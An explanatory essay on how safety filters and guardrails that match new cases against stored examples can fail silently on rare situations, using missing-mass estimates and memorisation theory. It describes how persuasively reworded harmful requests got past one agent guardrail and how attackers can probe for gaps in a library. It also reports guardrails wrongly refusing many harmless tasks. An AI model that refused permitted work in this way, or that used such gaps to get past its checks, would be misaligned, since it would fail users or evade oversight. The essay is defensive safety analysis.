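# Do safety mechanisms built on stored examples fail silently on rare situations?

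## What are exemplar-based safety mechanisms, and what is a silent failure?

An exemplar-based safety mechanism is a check on an AI system or online service that decides each new case by comparing it with stored past cases, called exemplars. Each exemplar has a label, such as "allow" or "block", and together the exemplars form the mechanism's library. Platforms use this method to screen uploaded images, and developers use it to filter chatbot prompts. It also appears in guardrails, which are separate checks that allow or block a model's inputs, outputs or actions, and in some proposals for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want. The main alternatives are written rules and trained classifiers. A trained classifier also learns from labelled examples, but it uses them only to set its parameters during training, not to decide new cases.

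These mechanisms are appealing largely because their libraries are easy to change. An operator who finds a new kind of harmful request can store an example of it without retraining anything. But a widely used system meets many kinds of situation that are each rare and together make up a sizeable share of its work (the long tail). For some of them, the library will contain few or no useful examples, and the mechanism may then give a poor verdict that looks just like a good one.

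### From image matching to precedents

The simplest of these mechanisms is hash matching, which platforms use to find known images of child sexual abuse. A hash is a short string of digits that serves as a file's fingerprint. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simplified version that turns a picture grey, divides it into 25 squares, and writes a 1 or a 0 for each square depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average. Near-identical pictures get near-identical strings. A new picture counts as a match if its hash lies within a set distance of one already in the database, so a known image usually remains recognisable after someone resizes it or adds a small watermark. The method compares only how the whole pictures look, so two similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different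 photographs of the same hamburger should not.

Hash matching therefore lets through, by design, any abuse image that nobody has yet identified. Sexton (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction on the technology*, reduces the method to the question "is this number in the database" and lists detecting unknown imagery as a job for other tools. Sexton is chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against the spread of such material. British regulation now makes the same distinction. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified abuse images, and separately extends hash matching to more services. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the duty to look for unknown material covers only content that users share publicly,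 and that the rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

Text filters extend the idea from near-copies to text with similar meanings. *RAR* (Buonocore and Parimbelli, 2025) describes a filter that adds decoy documents about malicious intentions to a database of ordinary reference material and flags each decoy. When a user asks a question, the filter retrieves the closest documents and rejects the question if enough of them are flagged, or if a flagged one ranks high enough. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter from Meta that retrieves the two nearest safe prompts and the two nearest unsafe ones, then gives all four to a language model, which judges whether the new prompt is safe.

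*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The guardrail has a memory of past attacks, in which each entry pairs the conditions for blocking a request with the conditions for permitting a harmless one that resembles it. For example, one entry covers requests for weapons framed as fiction or research. Its blocking conditions apply to requests for operational detail, and its permitting conditions apply to brainstorming about defensive safety protocols. After the guardrail retrieves entries, a language model discards those that do not apply to the request, and a second call to the model decides whether the request is safe.

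The most ambitious version treats exemplars as precedents whose verdicts guide later decisions on similar cases. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Case Repositories* as a complement to "constitutional" alignment, in which developers give a model a written set of principles. They argued that principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness give little guidance when values conflict or communities disagree, and that professions that face such questions, such as law and medicine, teach through case studies for that reason.

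Their process starts from a small set of real questions that people might ask an AI system. For legal advice, they gathered 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum, and held six workshops in which 20 legal experts named the facts that would change which answer is appropriate. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that collects and sells user data. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether minors play the games and whether the advertisers also collect data. GPT-4 then wrote variants of the question for each such fact. In one variant the advertisers collect nothing, in another they collect data but keep it to themselves, and in a third they share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful different styles of answer would be, from a refusal to a detailed reply with specific facts.

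This expands the library around the cases its builders started with. It helps less with kinds of questions that neither the forum nor the experts raised. Feng and colleagues acknowledged that new queries may have no closely related precedent and suggested adding them to the repository as they arrive, which requires somebody to notice them. The paper describes a method but does not test a model that uses the finished repository.

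### What the precedent experiments measured

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, ran such a test, using past decisions instead of a purpose-built repository. They argue that rules are worded imprecisely around edge cases, so different people read the same guideline differently, and that many of a community's norms are never written down. In their method, a computer retrieves the 15 past cases most similar to the new one. A person or a language model then marks each as a precedent or as not applicable. The most common verdict among the chosen precedents becomes the decision, even if the person or model would have decided differently.

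They tested this on two tasks. The first was deciding whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit forums, with the moderators' actual decisions as the correct answers. The second was deciding how toxic a social media post is on a five-point scale, as judged by two groups of people. Both groups had seen toxic posts online, but only one had been targeted. They recruited 35 Reddit users and 60 paid participants, ran the same tasks on GPT-4 Turbo, and compared decisions made from precedents with decisions made from the written guidelines.

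Precedents led to higher accuracy than guidelines in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 points for the language model. In the fifth group, AmItheAsshole, a forum where users judge each other's personal conflicts, the differences were not statistically significant. The binding rule seems to have mattered a lot. When participants saw the same retrieved cases but could give their own verdict, the four groups that had benefited showed no significant gain over guidelines, while AmItheAsshole surprisingly gained 20 points.

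These effects are large, but some rest on little data. The human result for the Coronavirus forum comes from a single batch of ten comments. A more serious limit for rare situations is that the figures don't separate comments that had a close precedent from those that had none. Chen and Zhang drew their precedents and test cases at random from the same collections and reported average accuracy for each group, so the figures show only that precedents help with a community's ordinary cases. The one hint of a difference is that accuracy levelled off after three retrieved cases in some groups but was still rising at ten in another. Chen and Zhang suspected that this depends on how many past cases closely resemble the new one.

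### The common pipeline

Apart from hash matching, these mechanisms follow much the same steps. First, an embedding model converts the new case into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. The library's exemplars have already been converted the same way. Second, the mechanism measures the distance from the new case to each exemplar, usually from the angle between their embeddings, and retrieves the k nearest, where k is a number the designer picks. Third, a decision component uses the retrieved exemplars to give a verdict. This component may be a counting rule, a small classifier or a language model that reads the exemplars alongside the new case.

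The second step assumes that exemplars with nearby embeddings are relevant, and that some stored exemplars are near enough to be useful. The first assumption is only roughly true. Lawyers search for precedents through indexes in which experts have recorded the facts that matter, whereas an off-the-shelf embedding reflects whatever similarities it learned in training. The search doesn't test the second assumption, because it always returns the k nearest exemplars, however far away they are. Hash matching uses a distance threshold, so it can return "no match".

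A nearest-neighbour vote shows what can follow from this. It is one of the simplest ways to turn retrieved exemplars into a decision. An exemplar at distance d gets a raw weight of exp(−d/τ), which shrinks as the distance grows. The constant τ (tau) sets how fast: with a small τ the closest exemplar decides almost alone, and with a large one the vote approaches a plain majority count. Dividing each raw weight by the total gives each exemplar's share:

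share of exemplar i = exp(−dᵢ/τ) / [exp(−d₁/τ) + … + exp(−dₖ/τ)]

The mechanism returns the verdict with the larger combined share. With k = 3 and τ = 0.1, we can compare a familiar request, which is close to its neighbours, with a rare one that is 0.6 further from each of them.

| Exemplar's verdict | Distance, familiar request | Raw weight | Distance, rare request | Raw weight | Share of vote, both requests |
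|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0.05 | 0.607 | 0.65 | 0.0015 | 67% |
| Block | 0.15 | 0.223 | 0.75 | 0.0006 | 24% |
| Allow | 0.25 | 0.082 | 0.85 | 0.0002 | 9% |

Both requests get a 91% vote to block. Adding the same amount to every distance multiplies every raw weight by the same factor, and dividing by the total weight cancels that factor. The total raw weight has dropped roughly four-hundredfold, from about 0.91 to 0.002. That drop is the only sign that the second request has no near neighbours, and the final vote leaves it out. Real distances will not all shift by the same amount. If all the neighbours are about equally remote, their shares even out and the vote becomes a majority count, which can still strongly favour one side. A language model given such remote exemplars may disregard those that do not fit instead of following this arithmetic, but nothing in the pipeline guarantees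 that it will.

### Three ways to get a rare case wrong

Suppose a hospice nurse asks a chatbot how much morphine would be dangerous for a frail patient who weighs 40 kilograms, and assume the filter should let the question through. The filter's library contains many questions about overdoses, nearly all with the verdict "block".

A coverage gap occurs when the library contains no exemplar that would settle the nurse's question correctly, for instance because no clinician's question about dosage was ever added. Library coverage is the share of incoming cases for which a suitable exemplar exists. A retrieval miss occurs when the library has a suitable exemplar, such as one phrased in clinical shorthand about opioid titration, but the search ranks a dozen plainly worded overdose questions ahead of it. A false match occurs when the filter retrieves an exemplar that looks similar but calls for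 the wrong verdict, such as a question from someone who wants to poison a relative, and applies that verdict to the nurse's question.

One decision can involve more than one of these failures. The search always returns k exemplars, so a coverage gap or a retrieval miss can lead to a false match, and an operator who reads the log afterwards will see only the false match. The distinction still matters because each failure needs a different repair. Adding exemplars will close a coverage gap but won't fix a retrieval miss, which needs a better embedding or a wider search. A false match calls for a check on whether the retrieved case applies.

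False matches also do more harm in safety work than elsewhere. According to *LiSA* (2026), a paper on guardrails that adapt through memory, a badly chosen memory gives a worse answer when an agent is using memory to complete a task, but in a guardrail a single one can lead to a privacy leak or to permission for something unsafe.

Exemplar-based mechanisms can both miss unsafe inputs and block safe ones. In Buonocore and Parimbelli's test, their filter missed about 11% of unsafe questions and blocked about 26% of safe ones. The filter's library held a decoy written for each of the 98 subtopics in the test, so the 11% miss rate is for topics the library already covered. On the same questions, Llama Guard 3, a trained classifier, missed 48.5% of the unsafe ones and blocked only about 2% of the safe ones. Choi and colleagues tested two earlier memory-based guardrails for agents, which refused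 between 28% and 53% of harmless tasks. They attribute this to memories that store attacks without harmless counterparts. Their own design refused 7% to 14% of harmless tasks, but it let through 53% of the harmful tasks that an attacker had reworded to sound persuasive.

The kinds of examples in the library affect which error a filter tends to make on a rare case. If the library contains only harmful examples, the filter is likely to let through a new kind of harm that resembles none of them and to block an unusual but legitimate request that resembles one.

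### Wrong, and silently wrong

A silent failure is a wrong decision that looks like a well-supported one and triggers no abstention, alert or review. Abstention means declining to decide and passing the case to a person or another mechanism. If the filter turns the nurse away with its usual refusal, the failure is silent. The failure is not silent if the filter holds the question back, records that it found no close precedent and sends the case to a reviewer. The nurse still waits, but someone can correct the decision and add the missing exemplar.

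Whether a failure is silent thus depends largely on what the designer has arranged for the moment when nothing in the library fits. The four designs for which a rule is on record look like this:

| Mechanism | When no stored case fits |
|---|---|
| Hash matching, as Ofcom describes it | The result is "no match", the same as for a harmless picture |
| The moderation filter of Buonocore and Parimbelli | The question goes on to the chatbot unless flagged documents fill the places anyway |
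| The agent guardrail of Choi and colleagues | The guard still answers "safe" or "unsafe", without the discarded entries |
| The precedent procedure of Chen and Zhang | The nearest retrieved case decides |

In the last row's procedure, a person or a model may examine all 15 retrieved cases and reject every one as inapplicable. The rules then treat the result as a tie at zero votes and give ties to the nearest case, so an exemplar the reviewer has just rejected determines the decision. The output is still "keep" or "remove". The empty list of precedents is enough to trigger an abstention, and a designer could route such cases to a moderator with very little extra work.

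When hash matching misses a new abuse image, it fails silently, because it returns the same result as it would for a harmless photograph. But everyone involved knows that the method misses new images as a class, and regulators can ask for a second tool to cover them. A filter that works on meaning has no such clear boundary, because it catches some new cases and misses others, and its operator cannot say in advance which.

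Wrong permissions are also harder to spot than wrong refusals. Buonocore and Parimbelli count it as an advantage that a moderator can trace every rejection to the document that caused it. That helps when the nurse is wrongly refused, because she may well complain and give the moderator a reason to look. When a harmful question passes the filter, there is no such document to find, and the person who asked it has no reason to complain.

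### The question, and the case on the other side

Whether these mechanisms fail silently on rare situations depends on two rates. The first is the error rate on cases for which the library holds few or no suitable exemplars, compared with the rate on cases for which it holds many. The second is the share of errors on rare cases that trigger no abstention, alert or review. The worry is justified if the mechanism errs markedly more often on rare cases and most of those errors trigger none of these responses. A mechanism that often errs on rare cases but refers most of them to a person causes cost and delay, which are easier to tolerate.

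A serious opposing hypothesis is that stored examples are exactly what rare cases need. A classifier compresses thousands of examples into one set of parameters, where an example that occurred once in training may leave little trace. A library keeps that example whole. Written rules tend to be vaguest about unusual cases, and Chen and Zhang found reason to prefer past decisions there. Buonocore and Parimbelli point out that when something new appears, such as a novel scam, an operator can immediately write a matching exemplar. On this view, a fair test compares the library with its alternatives on the same rare cases, since they also have little information about them.

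The two hypotheses differ on how much one added exemplar helps. Optimists expect the mechanism to handle the second case of a new kind correctly once the first is stored. Pessimists expect that the search will often miss that exemplar or apply it to cases it does not fit, and they can add that somebody had to notice the first case before it could be stored.

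## How many situations will have no precedent in the library?

How much this dispute matters depends on how often a case has no precedent in the library. Statisticians can estimate that frequency, even though nobody can list the kinds of situation the library lacks. They call it the missing mass, which is the probability that the next case is of a kind not in the library. If the missing mass is 10%, about one incoming prompt in ten has no precedent.

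### Estimating what has never been seen

The basic formula, which Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014) set out in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, applies equally to species, words and ciphers. Suppose that a library holds n cases drawn at random from live traffic, and that one kind of situation makes up a share p of that traffic. The next case is of this kind with probability p, and all n stored cases missed the kind with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying the two and adding up over all kinds gives

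expected missing mass = p₁(1 − p₁)ⁿ + p₂(1 − p₂)ⁿ + p₃(1 − p₃)ⁿ + …

Common kinds of situation add almost nothing to this sum, because a library of randomly drawn cases is nearly certain to include them. A library of 50,000 cases will almost never lack a kind that makes up one case in a thousand. It will lack a one-in-50,000 kind 37% of the time and a one-in-a-million kind 95% of the time.

The formula calls for the true frequencies, which no operator knows. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way round this that needs only the singletons, the kinds that appear exactly once in the sample:

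estimated missing mass = number of singletons ÷ number of cases

This works because, in a random sample, a singleton (the only case of its kind) is as likely to come last as anywhere else. If an operator samples 5,001 cases in random order and stores all but the last, the last case is of a new kind exactly when it is a singleton among the 5,001. The chance of that is the expected number of singletons among the 5,001 divided by 5,001, and the number of singletons in the library closely approximates that expected number. If 400 of the 5,000 stored cases are singletons, the estimate is 8%.

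The estimate is quite accurate for libraries of this size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for a library of n cases. The square root gives a typical error of at most about 1.1 percentage points with 5,000 cases and 0.35 points with 50,000. By a bound quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a random library of 50,000 cases also has less than a 1% chance of a missing mass more than one percentage point above the expected value.

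The estimate is less reliable for small libraries, and a guardrail's memory of past incidents may hold only a few dozen. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which occur once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. That is close to the example's assumed true value of 21%, but one more singleton in place of a repeated answer would have raised the estimate to 27%. The paper proposes a correction that pulls the estimate towards 50% when singletons dominate the sample. This doesn't solve the problem of small samples, since it moves the estimate here only to 20.4% and roughly matched the original estimate of missing mass in the paper's synthetic tests.

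### A world with 50,000 kinds of situation

Suppose that a moderation filter meets 50,000 kinds of situation whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. The law roughly fits the frequencies of words in a language. How well it fits requests to an AI system would depend on how finely one divides them, so the example is only an illustration. The formula above then gives these expected values for random libraries of three sizes:

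| Cases in library | Kinds it contains | Singletons | Missing mass | Share of traffic from kinds stored once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 2,300 | about 1,800 | 36.6% | 8.7% |
| 50,000 | about 12,700 | about 8,500 | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| 500,000 | about 41,000 | about 11,900 | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The smallest library contains under 5% of the kinds but has a precedent for 63% of the traffic, so such a mechanism can look good in a demonstration. Making the library ten times larger cuts the missing mass by only about half. The last column also matters, because when a kind has been stored only once, the search must find that single exemplar and its verdict must be right. With 50,000 stored cases, a quarter of the traffic has at most one exemplar of its kind.

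The largest library does much better, but a filter using it to make a million decisions a day would still receive about 24,000 cases of unseen kinds. Its low missing mass also depends on the assumption that only 50,000 kinds exist, which favours this library because it has collected most of them.

### When the list of kinds has no end

People keep inventing scams and new uses for chatbots, so an endless list may be more realistic. Suppose that the frequency of a kind falls as its rank to the power −s, with s above 1 so that the frequencies can add up to 100%. A library of n cases will probably contain the kinds that occur more often than about once in n cases, which are roughly the first n^(1/s) kinds in rank. The kinds beyond rank R together have a probability proportional to R^−(s−1). Putting n^(1/s) in place of R gives

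missing mass ∝ n^−(1 − 1/s)

This agrees with the general theory. Ben-Hamou and colleagues describe such tails by an index α, which *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021) gives as 1/s for this distribution.

At s = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, so halving the missing mass takes eight times as many cases. The formula for expected missing mass gives 5.5% for a library of 5,000 cases, 2.8% for 40,000 and 1.4% for 320,000. These figures start lower than in the previous example because the common kinds take up more of the traffic. The factor of eight is very sensitive to s. Halving takes four times as many cases at s = 2, but 64 times as many at s = 1.2 and about 2,000 times as many at s = 1.1.

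An operator can get some idea of the tail from the library. Ben-Hamou and colleagues explain that, for this type of tail, the ratio of singletons to distinct kinds approaches α as the sample grows. If the ratio settles near two-thirds, s is about 1.5. If the list of kinds is finite, the ratio keeps falling. In the Zipf example it falls from 81% to 67% to 29%, a sign that the library is starting to exhaust the list.

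### What the estimate takes for granted

All this assumes that reviewers agree on what counts as a kind. Almost any library contains examples of a kind as broad as "medical question", but nearly every prompt is new if each exact wording counts as its own kind. For a safety mechanism, it is useful to count two cases as the same kind when the same verdict applies to both for the same reasons. Reviewers won't always agree on when that is true, especially for unusual cases.

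Unseen cases can also be defined by distance, without agreed kinds. In *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, Maurer (2022) analyses a version in which a new case counts as unseen if it lies further than a chosen radius from every stored case. The leave-one-out estimate of how often this will happen is the share of stored cases that have no other stored case within the radius. In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) studied the related question of how much traffic lies near cases that were stored exactly once. Yi proved that the worst-case error is of the same order as in the classical problem, even though neighbourhoods can overlap. For a sample of 50,000, Yi's bound limits the typical error to about 2.2 percentage points. The proof requires the similarity relation to be fixed in advance, so an operator who tunes the radius on the same library loses the guarantee.

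However, closeness to a stored example doesn't guarantee the right verdict. The hospice nurse's question about morphine may lie well inside the radius of a poisoner's, and the test would then count it as seen. Conversely, some unseen cases are easy. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that driverless cars' perception systems can handle some rare scenes that nobody met during development. Missing mass therefore measures how often the library lacks a precedent, which is only one factor in the error rate.

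The estimate also assumes that the stored cases are a random sample of live traffic, but in many safety libraries they are not. If a filter's curators write one decoy for each harmful topic, every topic appears only once, so the formula gives a missing mass of 100%. If they then add a paraphrase of each decoy, the formula gives 0%, although the library still covers the same topics. The variants that Feng and colleagues generated from their seed questions would lower the estimate in the same way.

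When a library is built from reported failures, its singletons (the kinds of failure that appear only once) estimate the probability that the next report will be of a new kind. People seldom complain when the mechanism wrongly allows something, so a type of harm can be common in the traffic but absent from the reports. The estimate will then be misleadingly low for the traffic.

The world may also change after the operator collects the sample. Leake and Wilson (1999) say that any case library needs two regularities: similar problems must have similar solutions, and future problems must resemble past ones. They warn that neither is assured, and that the fit can deteriorate when users, tasks or the environment change. A new drug or payment app can suddenly create situations that an old library does not cover, without changing that library's singleton count.

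The missing mass for ordinary users does not apply to people who look for gaps, because they choose their cases, so it gives almost no protection against them. If the missing mass is 2.4%, someone who tries 100 random kinds of request has a 91% chance of reaching at least one that the library lacks. Someone who searches with more skill will need fewer attempts and can then repeat the successful request.

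Operators of curated and report-based libraries can simply measure the gap on separate data. For example, they can draw 1,000 random cases from current traffic and ask reviewers how many have no exemplar of the same kind. If 170 have none, the missing mass is about 17%, with a standard error of 1.2 points, however the library was built. Repeating the measurement will reveal drift, though it still reveals little about determined attackers.

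### Which exemplars can an operator delete?

Large libraries are slow to search, so operators also need to know which exemplars they can safely remove. Researchers in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting the solutions of stored ones, studied this question in the 1990s. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, defined the coverage of a case as the set of problems it can solve, and the reachability of a problem as the set of cases that can solve it. Coverage in this sense is a property of a single case, unlike library coverage, which is a share of traffic.

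Nobody can list all future problems, so Smyth and Keane used the stored cases as stand-ins for them. The coverage of a case then consists of the stored cases it can solve, and its reachability consists of the stored cases that can solve it. From these sets they derived four types of case and an order in which to delete them:

| Type | Definition | Possible example in a filter | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
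| Auxiliary | Another case that can solve it covers all that it covers and more | The twelfth plainly worded overdose question | First |
| Support | Belongs to a group of cases with the same coverage | One of three interchangeable accounts of a scam | Second |
| Spanning | Links areas that other cases cover independently | A question that overlaps both overdoses and prescribing | Third |
| Pivotal | No other stored case can solve it | The only clinician's question about opioid titration | Last |

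They tested this order on a small system for valuing houses, which started with 50 cases, could store at most 75, and faced 160 problems. Deleting by type kept the share of solvable problems at 100%, while random deletion reduced it to 86%. A standard policy that kept the cases that most improved speed, judged partly by how often the system used them, reduced it to 80%. Pruning a safety library by discarding the exemplars it seldom retrieves carries a similar risk. Pivotal cases tend to be outliers, so a rule based on frequent use may discard the ones with no substitute.

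If one case "solves" another whenever the two are close enough, a pivotal case is one that fails the leave-one-out test. The share of pivotal cases in a random library is then the Good–Turing estimate of the library's missing mass. The operator must calculate this share before pruning, because deleting auxiliary cases raises it without changing the traffic.

Later models refined the method. Smyth and McKenna (2000), in *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model*, build a smaller set with the same coverage by repeatedly choosing the case that covers the most others and setting aside everything it covers. They also score each case by how replaceable it is. A stored problem that four cases can solve gives each of them a quarter of a point, while a pivotal case gets a whole point for its own problem. Zhu and Yang (1999), in *Remembering to Add*, instead choose which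 cases to add.

In a safety library, "solves" would have to mean "leads to the right verdict". Smyth and McKenna's experiments on holidays and houses used a bare similarity threshold instead. With that threshold, an "allow" exemplar surrounded by "block" exemplars could look redundant, and pruning would remove the nurse's only precedent. Even with the stricter definition, these methods can protect only the coverage the library already has, because a kind of situation with no exemplar appears in none of the sets. Smyth and Keane acknowledged that their policies work less well when the stored cases represent future problems poorly.

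Leake and Mark Wilson (2011), in *How Many Cases Do You Need?*, used four public datasets, on subjects from internet advertisements to car ratings, to test whether such measures can show a developer when a library is large enough. Leave-one-out testing with all the stored cases tracked actual accuracy best overall. A score based on Smyth and McKenna's groups of related cases kept rising almost in a straight line after accuracy had levelled off, so a developer who relied on it would have kept adding cases for little gain. These were ordinary classification tasks on randomly divided data, the setting that most favours leave-one-out testing. Estimating accuracy this way would be much harder for a safety library that faces new kinds of misuse.

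### Why fixing known surprises may bring little

Safety engineers working on driverless cars face a similar problem. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University illustrated it with a calculation in the slides for *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. They will see about 1,000 surprises. If there are 100 kinds, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the developers will see every kind about ten times and can fix them all. But if there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, they will see only about 1% of the kinds. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

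The two cars have the same accident rate before the fixes and differ only in how their surprises are spread. Developers can tell which situation they are in by counting the singletons in the incident log. For the first car, almost no kind of surprise occurs exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be new is close to zero. For the second, about 990 of the 1,000 incidents are singletons, so the estimate is about 99%. The operator of a guardrail that stores each reported failure can run the same check, though people are less likely to notice and report an action the guardrail wrongly allowed than a crash.

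Koopman's second case is extreme because all 100,000 kinds of surprise are equally rare. If surprises followed the Zipf pattern with 50,000 kinds, fixing everything in a log of 1,000 incidents would prevent about half of future surprises. Doubling the log would add little, since 45% of future surprises would still remain. Koopman's argument therefore holds in full only when the tail is very flat, though with a Zipf tail it holds after the first round of fixes.

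The result also depends on how many kinds of surprise each fix repairs. Koopman's calculation assumes only one. If each fix repaired ten, fixing the 1,000 incidents would remove 10% of the surprises, and the distance between surprises would rise to 1.11 million miles. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which introduces Koopman's position paper on the subject, accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situation will help. It still concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing alone.

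In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman grants that developers don't need to catch every rare case, only enough to make the remaining risk acceptable, but he doubts they will do so soon. Many rare cases are new combinations of ordinary things, such as a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of things. The same is true of text, where a familiar request can mean something different depending on the user's job or purpose.

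Robotaxi companies have responded by having the car call a remote human assistant when its confidence is low. This lets the car get through rare cases without a precedent for each one, and Koopman considers it the practical answer for now. But it works only if the car detects that it needs help. According to Koopman, machine learning tends to be overconfident in these rare cases, and the problem is far from solved.

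## Does a rare precedent help when the library does contain it?

In the Zipf example above, a random library of 50,000 cases has no cases of the kinds of situation that make up 17% of traffic, and exactly one case each of the kinds that make up another 8%. As an operator adds cases, many kinds go from having no stored case to having one. That helps only if one stored case is enough to get later cases of its kind right.

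### The argument for keeping every oddity

The best argument that a rare precedent is enough comes from learning theory. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) tried to explain why neural networks tend to be most accurate when they fit nearly all their training examples, including odd ones that seem to teach nothing general. Feldman treated each class of data as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide into species, and then into close-ups, birds in foliage and birds in the sky. Some subpopulations are common, but a long tail of them are rare. The learner is not given the frequency of each subpopulation, and it often cannot predict a subpopulation's label until it has trained on an example from it. In a safety library, a subpopulation corresponds to a kind of situation.

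Feldman defined memorisation by leaving one example out:

memorisation of an example = chance of labelling it correctly after training with it − chance of labelling it correctly after training without it

Suppose a filter correctly allows the hospice nurse's morphine question 95% of the time with that question in its training data and 10% of the time without it. The question's memorisation score is the difference, 0.85. A plainly worded overdose question would score near zero, because the training data contains dozens of similar questions. A library that copies the label of the single nearest exemplar labels everything it stores correctly, since an exact copy lies at distance zero. By this definition, though, it memorises only the exemplars it would label wrongly if they were removed. The nurse's question is one of these if its nearest remaining neighbour is a blocked overdose question.

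The main theorem puts a price on failing to fit an example. For singletons, it gives

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong

The theorem has similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on. The price τ₁ (unrelated to the τ in the voting formula) is the average frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once among n examples:

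τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a kind, and E averages over the possible frequencies. The chance that a kind appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the ratio is the mean frequency of the kinds that appeared exactly once. In the simplest version of the model, a learner that gets a singleton wrong also gets every later case of that kind wrong, and τ₁ is how often those later cases arrive.

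Feldman worked this out for the same Zipf example, with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 cases. About 17% of the cases are singletons, and each one the learner does not fit adds about 0.47/n to its error rate. Multiplying the number of singletons by that amount gives the 8% above. With ten equally common labels, a learner that only guesses on singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%. With two labels, such as "allow" and "block", its error rate is 4 points above the best achievable rate of 8.5%.

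Nobody can tell which singletons are useful. In one of Feldman's examples, half the traffic comes from kinds with frequency 1/n and half from kinds with frequency 1/n². With a library of 10,000 cases, there are 5,000 atypical kinds that each occur once in 10,000 cases, and 50 million outlier kinds that each occur once in 100 million. The library will contain about 1,840 singletons of the first sort and 5,000 of the second. Each of the 1,840 covers a ten-thousandth of future traffic, while each of the 5,000 covers only a hundred-millionth. Both sorts appear just once in the library, so a learner has to fit them all to be sure of fitting the useful ones. This argument depends on there being enough kinds with frequencies near 1/n. If a distribution has none, ignoring the singletons does little harm.

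Even when some labels are wrong, fitting a singleton still helps on average if its recorded label is more likely to be correct than any other, although the benefit shrinks as that margin narrows. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that existing frameworks lump valid but unusual cases together with errors, even though the two affect fairness, robustness and privacy differently. The distinction also matters in a safety library, because if a reviewer wrongly marks a singleton "allow", no similar exemplar will outvote it, and it could let through a whole kind of harmful request. Feldman's theorem gives that mistake the same weight as an unnecessary refusal.

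### The condition that the argument needs

Real requests seldom repeat word for word, so a stored exemplar is useful only if its verdict carries over to other members of its kind. Feldman calls this condition coupling and defines it by comparing the learner's predictions for a stored example with its predictions for a random member of the same subpopulation. For subpopulations seen once, the two distributions may differ by at most 1 − λ₁, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If λ₁ is 1, the learner predicts the same thing for the stored example and the rest of its kind. Each unfitted singleton adds λ₁τ₁ to the theorem's lower bound on error, so the guaranteed benefit of fitting it shrinks to zero as λ₁ does.

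Feldman expects nearest-neighbour rules to meet this condition when subpopulations form tight enough clusters. Coupling is perfect if every member of a kind is closer to all the others of its kind than to any member of another kind. Whether that holds depends on the embedding. If a second clinician's question about morphine lies closer to a poisoner's question than to the nurse's, the nurse's exemplar will not determine how the second clinician's question is handled.

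### Single examples that mattered

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the predicted effect in networks that classify images. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images, because removing one image at a time and retraining would have taken millions of runs. For each image, they compared the networks that had seen it with those that had not. They then searched for pairs of a training image and a test image in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

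Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and 1,641 in the much larger ImageNet. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image. When they removed the influential training images from CIFAR-100 and retrained, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and the affected images accounted for nearly all of that loss.

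A single example can therefore make a large difference to the few cases that resemble it. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photos from the same series, which make the effect look larger. But over 80% of the pairs were weaker, and these usually showed similar scenes from different sources.

Another of their experiments is less encouraging for libraries. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained only that layer on random subsets. The number of memorised images fell from 18,099 to 38. Most of the memorisation had happened in the earlier layers, which had already learned to represent odd images similarly to others of their class. An exemplar-based mechanism often uses an off-the-shelf embedding model trained before the exemplars were collected, so storing an exemplar adds a label but does not bring later cases of the same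 kind closer to it. The experiment does not test such a library directly, because the frozen layers had already learned from every image. But it suggests that networks get much of the benefit of a rare example by adjusting how they represent it, which libraries usually don't do.

### A direct test with nearest neighbours

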